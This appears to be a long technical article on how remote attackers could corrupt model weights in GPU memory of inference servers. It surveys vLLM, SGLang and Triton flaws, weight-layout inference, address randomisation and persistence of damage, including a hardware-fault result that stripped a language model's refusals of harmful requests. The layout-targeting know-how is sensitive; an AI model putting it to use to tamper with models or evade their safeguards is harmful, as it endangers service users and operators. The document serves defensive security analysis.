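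Compute Sanitizer cannot detect such errors because every address involved lies inside a valid buffer. Cheong and colleagues built a tool, KVGuard, that records which requests may read or write each block and which of the block's entries contain data. With Qwen 2.5 14B, a language model with about 14 billion weights, KVGuard increased the time per generated token by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. Its records took up at most 0.11% of the cache's memory. Cheong and colleagues intend it for testing during development, not for live servers.

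### Who sets the parameter?

One bug that GPU-Fuzz found is in PyTorch's transposed convolution, an operator that networks use to enlarge their input. PyTorch correctly calculates the number of output values as a 64-bit integer, then copies it into a 32-bit integer that cannot exceed about 2.1 billion. A larger count loses its upper bits, so PyTorch starts the kernel with the wrong number of threads, and some of them write outside the buffer. Li and colleagues describe this as silent corruption in their case study, but their results list an error from one of NVIDIA's libraries, and a server might notice that error.

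The example that triggered the bug used a stride of 200 in each direction, while most networks use a stride of 1 or 2. The developer chooses the stride when designing the network, and someone who uploads a photograph cannot change it. The same is true of the output size for adaptive average pooling, an operator that shrinks its input to a set size. The example for that operator uses an output about 67 million values wide.

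The number of output values also grows with the size of the input, so a service that enlarges pictures at whatever size users send them might exceed 2.1 billion values even with an ordinary stride. At four bytes per value, such an output would take up about 8.6 GB, which fits on a data-centre GPU. The photograph site from the earlier example would be safe because it does not use this operator and shrinks every picture first. Anyone assessing such a bug report for a service should therefore check whether users can set the parameter it names and which sizes can still vary when the data reaches the GPU.

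Remote users control the size of the images they upload and the length of the text they send, but rarely the network's structure, strides or number format. They can also influence the shape of a batch by sending many requests at once, although the result depends on other traffic and the server's scheduler. Any other control they have depends on the type of input the service accepts.

| Input accepted | What the user chooses | What usually limits that choice |
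|---|---|---|
| Text only | Wording, length, generation options, when to send or cancel a request | Conversion to a fixed vocabulary of tokens; a maximum length |
| Images or video | All of the above, plus dimensions, file format and number of files | Decoding and resizing, if these happen before GPU code runs |
| Tensors (arrays of numbers) | The array's shape and every number in it | Only the checks that the server's developers have added |

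A service that accepts tensors gives an attacker the most freedom, because the input can skip the steps that normally turn a file into well-formed numbers. A service that accepts text gives the least freedom, but text can still cause harm.

### Requests that reach faulty GPU code

A flaw in vLLM comes fairly close to the threat model. *CVE-2026-73558* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes an integer overflow in one of vLLM's GPU kernels. The kernel locates each piece of its input by multiplying a position in the batch by twice the width of a layer. If the product is too large for the integer that holds it, the kernel computes the wrong location and processes another user's data. One user can then receive some or all of another user's result. vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.27.0.

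The model's design fixes the width of the layer, but the position increases with the number of tokens in the batch, which users collectively determine. As in the transposed convolution bug, a number becomes too large for its type, but here the cause is the size of the requests rather than an unusual setting. The published description covers only reads from the wrong address. A similar mistake in calculating a write address could corrupt data, and might affect the weights if the wrong address fell among them.

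Another vLLM flaw lets text alone send an invalid number to the GPU. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54234*, an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, certain sequences of requests cause vLLM to record a request's next token as −1, which is not a valid token. A check in the GPU code detects the bad value and stops the kernel, which crashes the worker process and aborts the requests of everyone using it. Without the check, the kernel would probably have read outside the table of weights it uses to look up tokens. The requests need not be malformed, since OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3542* lists ordinary features such as stop words, a minimum length and structured output among the contributing factors. The flaw arises during speculative decoding, and version 0.24.0 fixes it.

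A remote user cannot reach some flaws in GPU code because the model file triggers them. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50472* (2026) describes one in the vLLM kernels that unpack compressed weights from GGUF, a common file format for models. The code truncates large dimensions, so the kernel fills only part of a buffer, and the rest keeps old GPU memory contents, possibly including other users' data. OSV's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026) calls this a GPU buffer overflow in its title but describes the effect as exposure of old data. It lists the flaw as present from version 0.5.5 until a release candidate of 0.23.1. To exploit it, an attacker would have to get the operator to load a crafted file.

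The same applies to a more serious flaw in vLLM's host code. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22807* reports that vLLM could run Python code from a malicious model repository at startup, before handling any request. Version 0.14.0 fixed this.

### Remote flaws in host code

Remote users have reached memory errors more directly in the host program. Some vLLM clients can send prompt embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model) instead of text. vLLM accepts these as sparse tensors, which contain only the non-zero values and their positions. By default, PyTorch does not check that the positions are valid. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* describes how a crafted tensor could therefore make vLLM write out of bounds when it expanded the tensor to full size. This could cause a crash or possibly allow code execution on the server.

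vLLM's developers took several attempts to deal with this:

- In November 2025 they released version 0.11.1 as a fix. OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) points out that the fix only turned the feature off by default, so a server that had it on was still vulnerable.
- NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) gives 0.13.0 as the first version without the remaining flaw. It also mentions possible "write-what-where" corruption, another name for a controlled write.
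- Later versions had a new gap. The check depended on a setting shared by the whole process, and according to OSV's *CVE-2026-73557*, several embeddings arriving at once could interfere with it and let an invalid tensor through. Version 0.26.0 fixed this in 2026.

The attack on the weights requires a controlled write triggered by a remote request, but vLLM expands the tensor on the host, so the write lands in host memory and can't directly reach the weights in device memory. Operators whose own code expands user-supplied tensors on the GPU should check that it validates the positions first.

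Images have caused a similar problem in vLLM, which responded to invalid images with an error message containing a host memory address. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* estimates that this reduced the number of guesses needed to defeat address randomisation from four billion to about eight. An attacker could combine the leak with an overflow in the JPEG 2000 image decoder to run code on the server. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* traces that overflow to a separate flaw in the decoder and rates the combination as critical. vLLM fixed its part in version 0.14.1. Resizing images would not have helped, since the server has to decode an image before resizing it.

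A text prompt alone can crash a server that also handles images. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) describes prompts that spell out the markers vLLM uses internally for images and video. When vLLM tried to look up the missing image, the lookup failed and stopped the worker. The error occurred on the host and did not corrupt memory. Version 0.20.0 fixed it.

SGLang has had severe flaws in host code as well. The Hacker News' *SGLang CVE-2026-5760 (CVSS 9.8) Enables RCE via Malicious GGUF Model Files* (2026) reports one that lets an attacker run code through the server's reranking service, which sorts documents by relevance. The attack works only if the server uses a malicious model file. Action1's *CVE-2026-15974* lists several others. In one, a remote attacker who has not logged in can run code by sending crafted data in pickle, Python's format for storing objects. Operators should check their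 version of SGLang against each flaw separately.

### The Triton chain

The clearest case of a remote takeover involves Triton, the NVIDIA server that handled the photograph in the earlier example. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, published in August 2025 by the cloud security company Wiz, describes three flaws in Triton's host code (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334) that an attacker could combine to take over the server without logging in.

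Triton's Python backend runs models in a separate process and exchanges data with it through shared memory, which here means a region of host memory that both processes can access, not the shared memory on a GPU. Wiz found that an unusually large request could produce an error message containing the region's private name. Triton also lets clients name a region of host memory for their inputs and outputs, and it did not check whether that region belonged to the client. An attacker could therefore give Triton the private name, then read and change the backend's internal data through normal requests. According to Wiz, the attacker could then take over the server, but Wiz withheld the details of that step.

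Wiz reported the flaws to NVIDIA on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA published patches on 4 August. Operators need version 25.07 or later of both Triton and its Python backend.

| Flaw | Server | Trigger | Code at fault | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-73558 | vLLM | A batch large enough to overflow an integer | GPU | 0.27.0 |
| CVE-2026-54234 | vLLM | A sequence of ordinary text requests | Host; a GPU check then stops the worker | 0.24.0 |
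| CVE-2026-53923 | vLLM | A crafted model file | GPU | 0.23.1 release candidate |
| CVE-2025-62164 and its successors | vLLM | Crafted prompt embeddings | Host | 0.26.0 for the latest variant |
| CVE-2026-22778 | vLLM | A crafted image or video | Host | 0.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-44222 | vLLM | Text that imitates internal markers | Host | 0.20.0 |
| CVE-2025-23319, -23320, -23334 | Triton | A large request, then misuse of a client feature | Host | 25.07 |

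An attacker who controls the process that loaded the weights can overwrite them without a bug in a GPU kernel. That process already has their addresses and can copy new values over them, just as it copied the originals at start-up. The attacker would still depend on the weights staying loaded, but would not have to work out the memory layout from outside.

Wiz lists theft of the model, theft of users' data and altered responses as possible consequences of a takeover, but does not describe anyone changing weights. An attacker who has taken over the server can more easily give users wrong answers by changing each answer before the server sends it. Host flaws therefore make it more plausible that a stranger could corrupt a service's output, but give that attacker less reason to attack the GPU.

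### Attacks so far, and bugs found by AI

MITRE's record on prompt embeddings listed no known exploitation when it was assessed on 24 November 2025, but attackers have targeted related software. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports on decoy servers that Wiz set up to record attacks. Some decoys imitated LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to language models, and others imitated servers that connect models to outside tools. The intruders ran commands, stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency. They could do all this without altering a model, and stolen credentials and computing time are easier to turn into money than a classifier that gives wrong answers.

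AI systems have also begun to find flaws in this software. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how Wiz used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to search LiteLLM's source code for places where user input could be executed. The search uncovered two flaws. One let an attacker open a session with an arbitrary access token, and the other let a logged-in user run code with full control of the machine. Wiz also scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM installations on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login.

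LiteLLM is a gateway that does not need a GPU, and its flaws were in host code. But the GPU kernels of PyTorch and vLLM are open source too, and an AI system can search them in the same way for sizes and positions that depend on a request. The number of known memory bugs in GPU code will probably rise, so operators can't take the lack of a published exploit for their framework as evidence that its kernels are safe.

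## How could a remote attacker know where the weights are?

Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the weight layout. They ran the victim themselves, so they didn't have to work out the layout from outside. A real attacker who had found a reachable bug would still have to decide which part of memory to target.

Four kinds of knowledge could help:

- The architecture is the plan of the network, meaning the number, type and size of its layers.
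- The weight values are the numbers themselves.
- The weight layout is which weight lies at which address in device memory, in what order and number format.
- The code address is the location of the instructions that the attacker wants the GPU to execute, whether they came with the request or were already there.

An attacker can know how a model's weights are laid out in memory without knowing their values. When a company retrains an open model on its own data, the new values are secret, but the tensors usually keep their shapes. Anyone who can work out the open model's layout can then work out the private model's.

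| Type of write | Architecture | Weight values | Weight layout | Code address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow into adjacent data | Not needed | Not needed | Only the distance from the buffer to the weights | Not needed |
| Controlled write by injected code | Needed to pick out a layer | Needed only for a precise change in behaviour | Needed | Needed, for the injected instructions |
| Uncontrolled write by reused code | Needed to pick out a layer | Not needed | Needed | Needed, for the existing fragment |

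Most earlier attacks on weights in memory required more knowledge and access than Guo and colleagues needed. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, compare several attacks that flip individual bits. Two of them, DeepHammer and T-BFA, require the architecture, the weight values and permission to read the victim's files. Attackers who can flip only a few bits use the weight values to calculate which flips would do the most damage. Guo and colleagues overwrote at least a tenth of a layer at a time, so they could be less selective.

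### A worked example

Suppose a server loads ResNet-18 one tensor at a time and places each tensor directly after the one before. The address of any weight is then

address = base + tensor offset + index × bytes per number

where the base is the address at which the first tensor begins, the tensor offset is the distance from there to the tensor that contains the weight, and the index is the weight's position in that tensor, counting from zero.

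The first layer is a convolution with 64 filters. Each filter has a 7 by 7 grid of weights for each of the three colours, so the layer has 64 × 3 × 7 × 7 = 9,408 weights. At four bytes each, they take up 37,632 bytes. PyTorch normally stores them filter by filter, then colour by colour, then row by row. Counting everything from zero, the weight in filter 10, colour 2, row 3 and column 4 has the index

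((10 × 3 + 2) × 7 + 3) × 7 + 4 = 1,593

and begins 1,593 × 4 = 6,372 bytes after the base. PyTorch also has an optional format that puts the three colours of each grid position side by side. In that format, the same weight has the index 1,547.

Real layouts also contain gaps. The allocator, the part of the software that hands out memory, usually rounds each request up to a whole number of blocks. The first layer fills exactly 147 blocks of 256 bytes, but 73.5 blocks of 512 bytes, so an allocator with the larger blocks leaves 256 bytes unused. After the first layer come five small tensors from a step that rescales its output, and then the second convolution layer. This is where each would start under the two rounding rules:

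| Tensor | Size in bytes | Offset with 256-byte blocks | Offset with 512-byte blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 37,632 | 0 | 0 |
| Scale | 256 | 37,632 | 37,888 |
| Shift | 256 | 37,888 | 38,400 |
| Running mean | 256 | 38,144 | 38,912 |
| Running variance | 256 | 38,400 | 39,424 |
| Batch counter | 8 | 38,656 | 39,936 |
| Second convolution | 147,456 | 38,912 | 40,448 |

By the second convolution, the two layouts differ by 1,536 bytes, or 384 weights, and the difference grows in later layers. A new release of the software can change the rounding rule, which moves almost every tensor. It can also load the tensors in a different order, merge several into one, or reserve a working buffer before it loads the weights.

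An attacker who wants to change one particular weight therefore needs to know the exact software version and probably the settings. Precision matters much less to an attacker who only wants to damage the second convolution. That layer has 36,864 weights, so a large write that starts 384 weights too early or too late would still land mostly inside it.

### Reproducing the server at home

If the same software would produce the same memory layout on another server, an attacker can learn the layout without reading it from the victim's server. With an open model, the attacker can install that software on a similar GPU, load the model and look up the addresses.

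A remote attacker can infer where the weights are only if memory allocation is predictable, and there is some evidence that it is. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how PyTorch reserves large contiguous stretches of address space and assigns physical memory to them in a predictable order. vLLM also allocates contiguous blocks for each layer's weights. The weights end up in the order the server loads them, which is roughly the order it uses them. In one example from the paper, five consecutive layers began at evenly spaced addresses.

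Jain and colleagues also measured how often a continuous range of a program's addresses corresponds to continuous physical memory, and found 91% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and 96% for Qwen 3 with 14 billion. But a remote attacker mainly needs the program's own addresses to be the same on two machines, or after a restart, and they did not measure that.

The server loads the weights before it handles any requests, which helps the attacker because the weights' position then depends on the software and its settings, and hardly at all on traffic. Buffers for uploaded pictures are allocated later and often reuse memory that earlier requests have freed, so the distance between a picture and the weights can change with every request. A plain overflow from a picture into the weights may therefore be harder to aim than a write to a full address, even though in principle it requires less knowledge.

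Code addresses can be just as repeatable. Guo and colleagues say that under vGPU, an attacker who has examined one NVIDIA GPU's memory can reuse the addresses of code fragments on every GPU of the same generation with the same CUDA version. Roels and colleagues also say the version matters, because the available fragments change whenever NVIDIA updates the library that contains them.

The attacker then has to find out what the victim runs. Many operators use ready-made packages published by NVIDIA or the vLLM project. Triton and vLLM report their version number to anyone who can reach the right network address, unless the operator blocks access. The settings are harder to discover, including the number format, the number of GPUs, and any other models the server loaded first.

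### Less convenient targets

#### Proprietary models

If nobody outside the company has the model, an attacker can't reproduce the server exactly but may still know the architecture. Chen and colleagues point out that most commercial networks build on published designs, and that researchers have recovered the details of unpublished ones indirectly. An attacker who knows the architecture can load a copy filled with random numbers instead, because the memory layout depends on the tensors' shapes, not their values.

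Chen and colleagues took a similar approach. They attacked networks compiled into stand-alone CPU programs, changing the program code instead of the weights. They built several programs with the same architecture but different weights, then looked for bits that broke all of them when flipped. About 70% of the bits they picked this way also worked against a victim whose weights they did not know, compared with 2% for a simpler search. This shows that keeping the weight values secret gives limited protection against someone who only wants to break the model, although the result doesn't carry over directly to weights on a GPU.

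If the architecture is secret as well, the attacker has no copy of the model to run and measure where the weights are placed in memory. The largest AI companies often run their own serving software, which makes tests on the attacker's own hardware even less useful.

#### Unknown versions

An attacker who doesn't know the version can prepare a layout for each likely release and try them in turn. There are far fewer releases than possible addresses, but each wrong attempt could crash the server or cause damage that the operator notices.

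#### Several GPUs

Large models often need more than one GPU. The server may give whole layers to each GPU or split every layer among them. If two GPUs each hold half of every large matrix, most offsets are roughly half what they would be on one GPU. The attacker therefore has to know how many GPUs share the model and how the server divides it.

Splitting a model across GPUs does not necessarily limit the damage to one GPU. When every layer is split, all the GPUs usually run the same kernels on the same request, so one request might trigger the bug on each of them. Their memory layouts would also be similar, because each GPU holds a slice of the same shape.

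#### Quantised weights

Operators often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. The first layer of ResNet-18 would shrink from 37,632 bytes at 32 bits per weight to 9,408 at eight bits, or to 4,704 at four bits. An eight-byte write covers two weights at 32 bits and sixteen at four bits.

Quantised formats also store scale factors, which convert the small integers back into ordinary numbers. Many of these formats rearrange the weights to suit a particular kernel, so the formula above gives the wrong address unless the attacker accounts for the new order. But each scale factor applies to a whole group of weights, so an attacker who knows where the scale factors are can change a group with one write.

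### Does address randomisation hide the weights?

Address randomisation is meant to defeat this kind of rehearsal by making addresses on the real server differ from those on the attacker's copy. *Oreo* (2024), a study of attacks on the technique, explains that the system usually chooses a secret offset and shifts a whole region of code or data by it. Everything inside the region keeps its relative position, so an attacker who learns one address can calculate the others.

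Guo and colleagues found that, on a machine without virtualisation, CUDA randomises the locations of both code and data according to the operating system's setting, which can be off, partial or full. They ran all their attacks on neural networks under vGPU (version 15.4, with CUDA 12.4), where randomisation has no effect, so their results don't show that an attacker could find weights whose locations are randomised.

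They also found that, outside virtual machines, the driver library that supplies reusable code stayed at a fixed address even under full randomisation, because NVIDIA had not compiled it in a form that can move. They could not tell why. An attacker would therefore know the address of the code, but would still need the address of the weights.

Roels and colleagues contradicted this finding in March 2025. They tested a Quadro T400 without virtualisation and found that CUDA randomised the library's address along with the other code's. Their driver (560.35.05) and CUDA version (12.6) were newer than any that Guo and colleagues had tested, so NVIDIA may have started randomising the library's address between those versions, though neither team confirmed a change. It is safer for operators with older drivers to assume that the address is fixed. Roels and colleagues did not test vGPU, so their result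 is not evidence that randomisation now works there.

#### Guessing or leaking the offset

Roels and colleagues still considered the randomisation weak. It changes at most 20 bits of an address, which allows 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 positions. It shifts all code by the same offset and chooses a new one only when the process starts.

An attacker would need about 524,000 attempts on average if the process survived every wrong guess. If every wrong guess forced a restart, the offset would change each time and the average would rise to about a million. vLLM's invalid-token flaw suggests that the second case is more realistic for that server, because the stopped kernel crashed the worker process. An operator should notice a few hundred crashes, far fewer than the attack would probably need.

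Leaking an address is more practical than guessing it. According to Roels and colleagues, a bug that reads past the end of a buffer can reveal part of the loaded code, which contains addresses, and constant memory holds a table of function pointers. An attacker would need such a bug in addition to the first, or a way to make the first one return data. Guo and colleagues also suggest side channels, which reveal information indirectly, for example through the time an operation takes. Most of those techniques require the attacker to run a program on the same GPU, which a remote user usually can't do.

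Weights at randomised addresses may be easier to find once injected code is running. A kernel that multiplies an input by a layer's weights must receive their address, so the attacker's instructions could in principle look for it among the kernel's arguments. Neither team tried this, but in GHOST-ATTACK Roh and colleagues followed pointers through host memory in a similar way. They found that the CUDA runtime library places one region at the same address in every run. That region contains a pointer to the heap, where the library keeps a list of the process's memory sections. This one fixed address was therefore enough to undo the address randomisation of the whole host program.

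Guo and six other researchers have since written a paper on GPU address randomisation, *Demystifying and Exploiting ASLR on NVIDIA GPUs*. Guo's home page, *Yanan (Yaya) Guo*, lists it for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The title implies that weaknesses remain, so the paper is worth reading before relying on this defence.

Operators can restart the server several times and record the address of the same weight tensor each time. If the address never changes, randomisation is not protecting the weights on that system.

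### Shuffling the layout with CloakLM

Jain and colleagues built CloakLM, which deliberately makes the layout irregular to prevent theft by observers outside the serving software, such as someone who records traffic between the host and GPU or copies raw device memory. Such an observer gets unlabeled bytes and relies on the regular layout to reconstruct the model.

CloakLM has three tiers. The measurements come from L40S GPUs running vLLM. The last column is an assessment of how each tier would affect the attack by Guo and colleagues, since Jain and colleagues did not test that attack.

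| Tier | What it does | Measured cost | Effect on a faulty write inside the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic on the host–GPU link | Fills spare capacity with dummy transfers | Adds 9.1 seconds to loading for a model with 8 billion weights, and 35.5 seconds for 30 billion | None |
| Shuffling of virtual addresses | Loads the layers in random order at start-up | Negligible | Hides which layer is where |
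| Remapping of physical pages | Scatters the weights across device memory in 2 MB pages | About 1.5 seconds per GPU for each shuffle | None |

CloakLM worked well against the thefts it was designed for. Jain and colleagues could reassemble up to 11 GB of a Llama model from a copy of device memory in about eight hours, but with CloakLM on they could not reassemble even 64 MB in that time. The dummy traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB out of the GPU from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. In a simulation of an observer on the link, shuffling alone reduced the stolen model's accuracy from about 90% to about 50%, which is no better than chance for a classifier with two categories.

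None of the tiers measurably slowed the processing of individual requests. Remapping does interrupt the service, however, so its effect on performance depends on how often the operator repeats it. Jain and colleagues call this effect negligible when remapping happens once every 1,000 model steps, and elsewhere report stable performance when it happens once every 1,500.

CloakLM isn't designed to stop attacks that exploit a bug inside the server process. Jain and colleagues assume that the serving software is trustworthy, and they explicitly exclude attackers who can alter its kernels. The dummy traffic doesn't stop an attacker whose request arrives by the normal route. Physical remapping doesn't help either, because kernels use virtual addresses, and CloakLM deliberately keeps those valid when it moves the physical pages. A faulty kernel that writes to the old virtual address therefore still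 reaches the same weight.

Shuffling the virtual addresses would be some obstacle. Suppose a model has 32 layers of equal size, and an attacker targets the address the first layer had on their own copy. On the real server, they have a 1 in 32 chance of hitting that layer. This could spoil an attack that depends on a particular layer, and certainly one that depends on particular weights. But in the other 31 cases, the write still hits weights in another layer.

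This tier might be most useful under vGPU, where address randomisation does nothing. CloakLM takes its random order from the host's operating system, so it should not depend on CUDA's randomisation. But the region as a whole and any code that the attacker wants to reuse would stay where they were.

### Attacking with partial knowledge or none

An attacker who knows roughly where the weights are, but not their order, can overwrite a whole range of addresses, which requires only a starting point and a length. The sample instructions that Guo and colleagues published for their code-injection attack fill a continuous range with a single value. But their accuracy tests covered only the first layer, so the tests don't show what the same write would do at a random place in the network.

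An attacker who doesn't know where the weights are is more likely to hit one if the model is large. A model with 14 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 28 GB, or about 60% of the memory on the 46 GB GPUs that Jain and colleagues used. A write to a random location in the GPU's memory would probably hit a weight. ResNet-18 would take up only about 0.1% of the same memory, so a random write would almost certainly miss its weights.

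The attacker has to choose a virtual address, and NVIDIA GPUs use 49-bit addresses, which gives about 563 trillion possibilities. Only about one in 20,000 would fall within the 28 GB of weights, or one in 12.6 million for ResNet-18. Most of the others correspond to no memory, and a kernel that uses one stops with an error, so an attacker with no information about the layout would probably cause a crash.

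An attacker using a plain overflow doesn't need to choose an address, because the write starts from a valid buffer and continues into adjacent memory. But an overflow from a thread's stack would have to cover a large range of addresses before reaching any weights. On the GPU that Guo and colleagues studied most closely, stack addresses were at least 268 million bytes away from global memory, so a continuous overflow would need an enormous upload, even with the generic instructions that permit such a write.

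Attackers can also learn from failed attempts. They can send the server an ordinary picture before and after each attempt, and if the answer changes, they have hit something important. When a wrong guess crashes the server, working randomisation moves the targets at the next start, so the attacker can't use that guess to narrow the search. Under vGPU, the restarted server is likely to put everything back in the same place, so the attacker can rule out that address and try the next one.

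## Why do weights stay in GPU memory, and how long does damage last?

Once an attacker changes a weight, every later answer from that copy of the model depends on the wrong value until something replaces it. Normal request handling doesn't replace it, because model servers load the weights once and then only read them. They do this mainly because loading is slow.

### The cost of loading

A language model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 GB. The weights travel from the host's memory to the GPU over PCIe, the standard link between the two. At 30 GB/s, the copy takes 14 / 30 ≈ 0.47 seconds. *Cloudburst*, an engineering blog post about starting servers quickly, gives a PCIe speed of 64 GB/s for its test machine, which would reduce the time to 0.22 seconds.

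That is a long delay compared with the time a loaded model takes to start replying. *InstantInfer* (2026), a study of start-up delays, measured 0.08 to 0.81 seconds from the arrival of a 1,000-token request to the first token of the reply when the model was already loaded. Copying the weights for every request would also limit how many requests the server could handle. At 30 GB/s, the link can deliver the whole model only about twice a second, so a server that handled requests one by one could answer at most about two per second, however fast its GPU.

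Loading is slower in practice than the link speed suggests. In *Breaking the Ice*, Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) found that vLLM's loading time grows in proportion to the model's size. A model with 16 billion weights took nearly five seconds to load, even though the files were already in host memory. That works out to 6 to 7 GB/s.

Starting a server from nothing involves more than loading weights. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, timed vLLM with a 7-billion-weight model on a machine that had never run it. The start took 74.3 seconds, including 6.9 to read the weights from a local disk and copy them to the GPU, 24.4 to compile the model, about 25 to set up the server's processes, and 12.6 to work out how much memory to give the KV cache. With much larger models, loading the weights takes most of the time. LMSYS's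 *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) reports that SGLang needed about 527 seconds to start a model with a trillion weights on eight GPUs, including 495 seconds to load the weights.

The argument from speed is much weaker for a small classifier. The 44.7 MB of ResNet-18 would cross a 30 GB/s link in about 1.5 milliseconds, a delay that a visitor to the photograph site would not notice. Its weights stay loaded mostly because serving software is built that way. According to NVIDIA's *Model Management*, part of the Triton documentation, Triton by default loads every model at start-up and rejects later commands to load or unload one. It also ignores changes to the model files, so a new weight file on the disk has no effect until the operator restarts the server. Triton has two other modes. One accepts load and unload commands, and the other, which NVIDIA advises against in production, checks the files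 for changes at regular intervals.

### Temporary and lasting faults

Most data in GPU memory does not last long. Each new request's picture and intermediate results soon overwrite those of the previous request, so an error in that data usually spoils only one answer. Weights stay in memory longer, and as Jain and colleagues point out, one deployment may use the same loaded weights for millions of requests.

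In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) produced both kinds of error in the laboratory by holding a small coil over the chips of NVIDIA Jetson boards, compact computers for robots and similar devices. They used electromagnetic pulses from the coil, rather than a software bug, to garble data moving to or from memory. One board ran a neural network that controlled a robot arm by turning camera pictures into planned movements.

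A pulse delivered while the network was running corrupted one plan. In the worst cases the arm swung through most of its range, but the next plans were correct and brought it back within about two seconds. Such a pulse can corrupt a weight as the GPU reads it without changing the stored copy, so the next read is correct.

The researchers then fired pulses while the board was copying part of the network's weights into GPU memory at start-up. Of 163 loads, 17% ended with corrupted weights and 1.2% crashed. Each corrupted load had only one to six garbled blocks of 16 bytes, but the errors stayed until the next load. In 59% of the corrupted loads, the network produced "not a number", an error value that the robot's software normally detects and then stops the robot. In another 33%, it produced erratic movements. In the rest, the plans barely changed.

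Lasting damage can also be hard to notice. On a newer board running vLLM, a pulse during loading disabled part of one layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. The model refused 98 of 100 harmful requests before the pulse and between 23 and 35 afterward. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 47% to 46%, so an operator who tried a few ordinary questions would probably have found nothing wrong.

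Horvath and colleagues needed physical access to the board, so their success rates don't show how often a remote attack would work. But their finding about persistence applies to remote attacks, because a faulty write by a GPU kernel also changes the stored copy. They add that vLLM and Ollama, another popular model server, don't check the weights once they are in memory.

### Counting the affected answers

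The number of answers that a server computes with corrupted weights is

affected answers = request rate × time until reload or detection × share of traffic on the corrupted replica

where a replica is one running copy of the model. A service that receives 50 requests a second handles 50 × 86,400 = 4.32 million in a day. If it has a single replica, the corruption affects all of them. If it spreads the same traffic evenly over four replicas and one is corrupted, the corruption affects a quarter, or 1.08 million.

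| Time until reload or detection | One replica | One corrupted replica of four |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 15,000 | 3,750 |
| 1 hour | 180,000 | 45,000 |
| 1 day | 4,320,000 | 1,080,000 |
| 30 days | 129,600,000 | 32,400,000 |

These figures are upper limits on the number of wrong answers, since a damaged model may still get some right. Detection limits that number only if the operator then takes the replica out of service.

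Spreading traffic across replicas reduces the share of affected answers more than the share of affected users. If the service assigns each request to one of four replicas at random, a user who sends ten requests has a 1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94% chance of getting at least one answer from the corrupted replica. The attacker can also resend the crafted request. If every attempt succeeded, corrupting all four replicas would take about eight requests on average, and the share of affected traffic would rise to 100%.

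The duration of the damage is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate. If a service restarts every night, damage from an attack at a random time lasts half a day on average, but an attacker who learns when the restart happens can strike just afterward and make the damage last almost a full day. The restart removes the wrong values but doesn't fix the bug, so the attacker can repeat the attack the next morning.

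Automatic monitoring may not shorten the time that damage lasts. Many services run on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, which can check whether a process still responds and kill it if it doesn't. A server with corrupted weights still responds, so it would pass this check.

### What replaces corrupted weights?

Services reload their weights for reasons unrelated to security. *FlashBoot* (2026), which presents a system for faster loading, lists four: starting a new service, bringing back a model after an idle period, adding replicas when traffic rises, and recovering from failures. Whether a reload removes corruption depends on where the weights are loaded from.

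| Event | Usual result | When corruption can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Crash and restart | The server reloads the weights from disk | Another process has kept them in GPU memory |
| Scaling down to zero | The weights disappear with the last replica | The platform keeps an idle model's weights in GPU memory |
| Scaling up | New replicas are clean, but the corrupted one keeps running | New replicas copy their weights from the corrupted one |
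| Switching between models | The server reloads the weights when it needs the model again | The server saved them from the GPU to host memory |
| Rolling update | Each replacement loads the new version | The update changes only a setting and does not reload the model |

#### Crashes

A crash normally clears the damage. NVIDIA's *Restore LLM Inference Capacity in Seconds with Shadow Engine Recovery* explains that GPU memory belongs to the process that reserved it and the driver releases it when that process ends. A replacement process then has to load the weights from storage again.

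This disrupts a busy service. NVIDIA killed one of two servers running GLM-5.2, a large language model, and took 283 seconds to restore it. About half of the requests after the failure waited more than five seconds for their first token. Developers have therefore built ways to keep weights in GPU memory through a crash.

In NVIDIA's version, a separate process called the GPU Memory Service holds the weights, and a standby server on the same GPU takes over using the same copy. The takeover took 7.3 seconds in the test with GLM-5.2. LMSYS describes a similar process, the Weight Cache Daemon, for SGLang. It cut the weight loading time for a trillion-weight model from 495 seconds to 0.63 seconds.

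With either system, a restarted server would reuse any wrong values in the shared copy. SGLang's daemon compares details such as the model's name, number format and software version before a new server may use the weights, but LMSYS does not mention comparing the weights themselves with the file on disk. Several services on one GPU can also share the daemon's copy, so a request to one could corrupt the answers of the others. Restarting only the daemon wouldn't help servers already running, because they keep using the old memory.

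NVIDIA's system may have an advantage here because its servers map the shared weights as read-only. Guo and colleagues found that setting the read-only bit in the GPU's page table blocks writes to that page. If NVIDIA's system sets the same bit, it would block the faulty write. However, NVIDIA presents the feature as a way to recover quickly and reports no test against an attack.

Neither system is standard yet. SGLang's daemon is off by default, and NVIDIA's *Shadow Engine Failover* calls the standby feature experimental. For most operators, a crash still leads to a clean reload. This limits clumsy attacks, because if a write damages some weights and then crashes the server, the reload usually removes the damage.

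#### Scaling

Some cloud platforms start a replica of a model when requests arrive and stop it when the requests end. Kim and colleagues note that most models on such platforms receive requests rarely, or in bursts separated by long idle periods. Corruption in one of these replicas would affect few answers, because the request rate is low and the replica doesn't run for long. A popular model may never be idle long enough for the platform to stop it.

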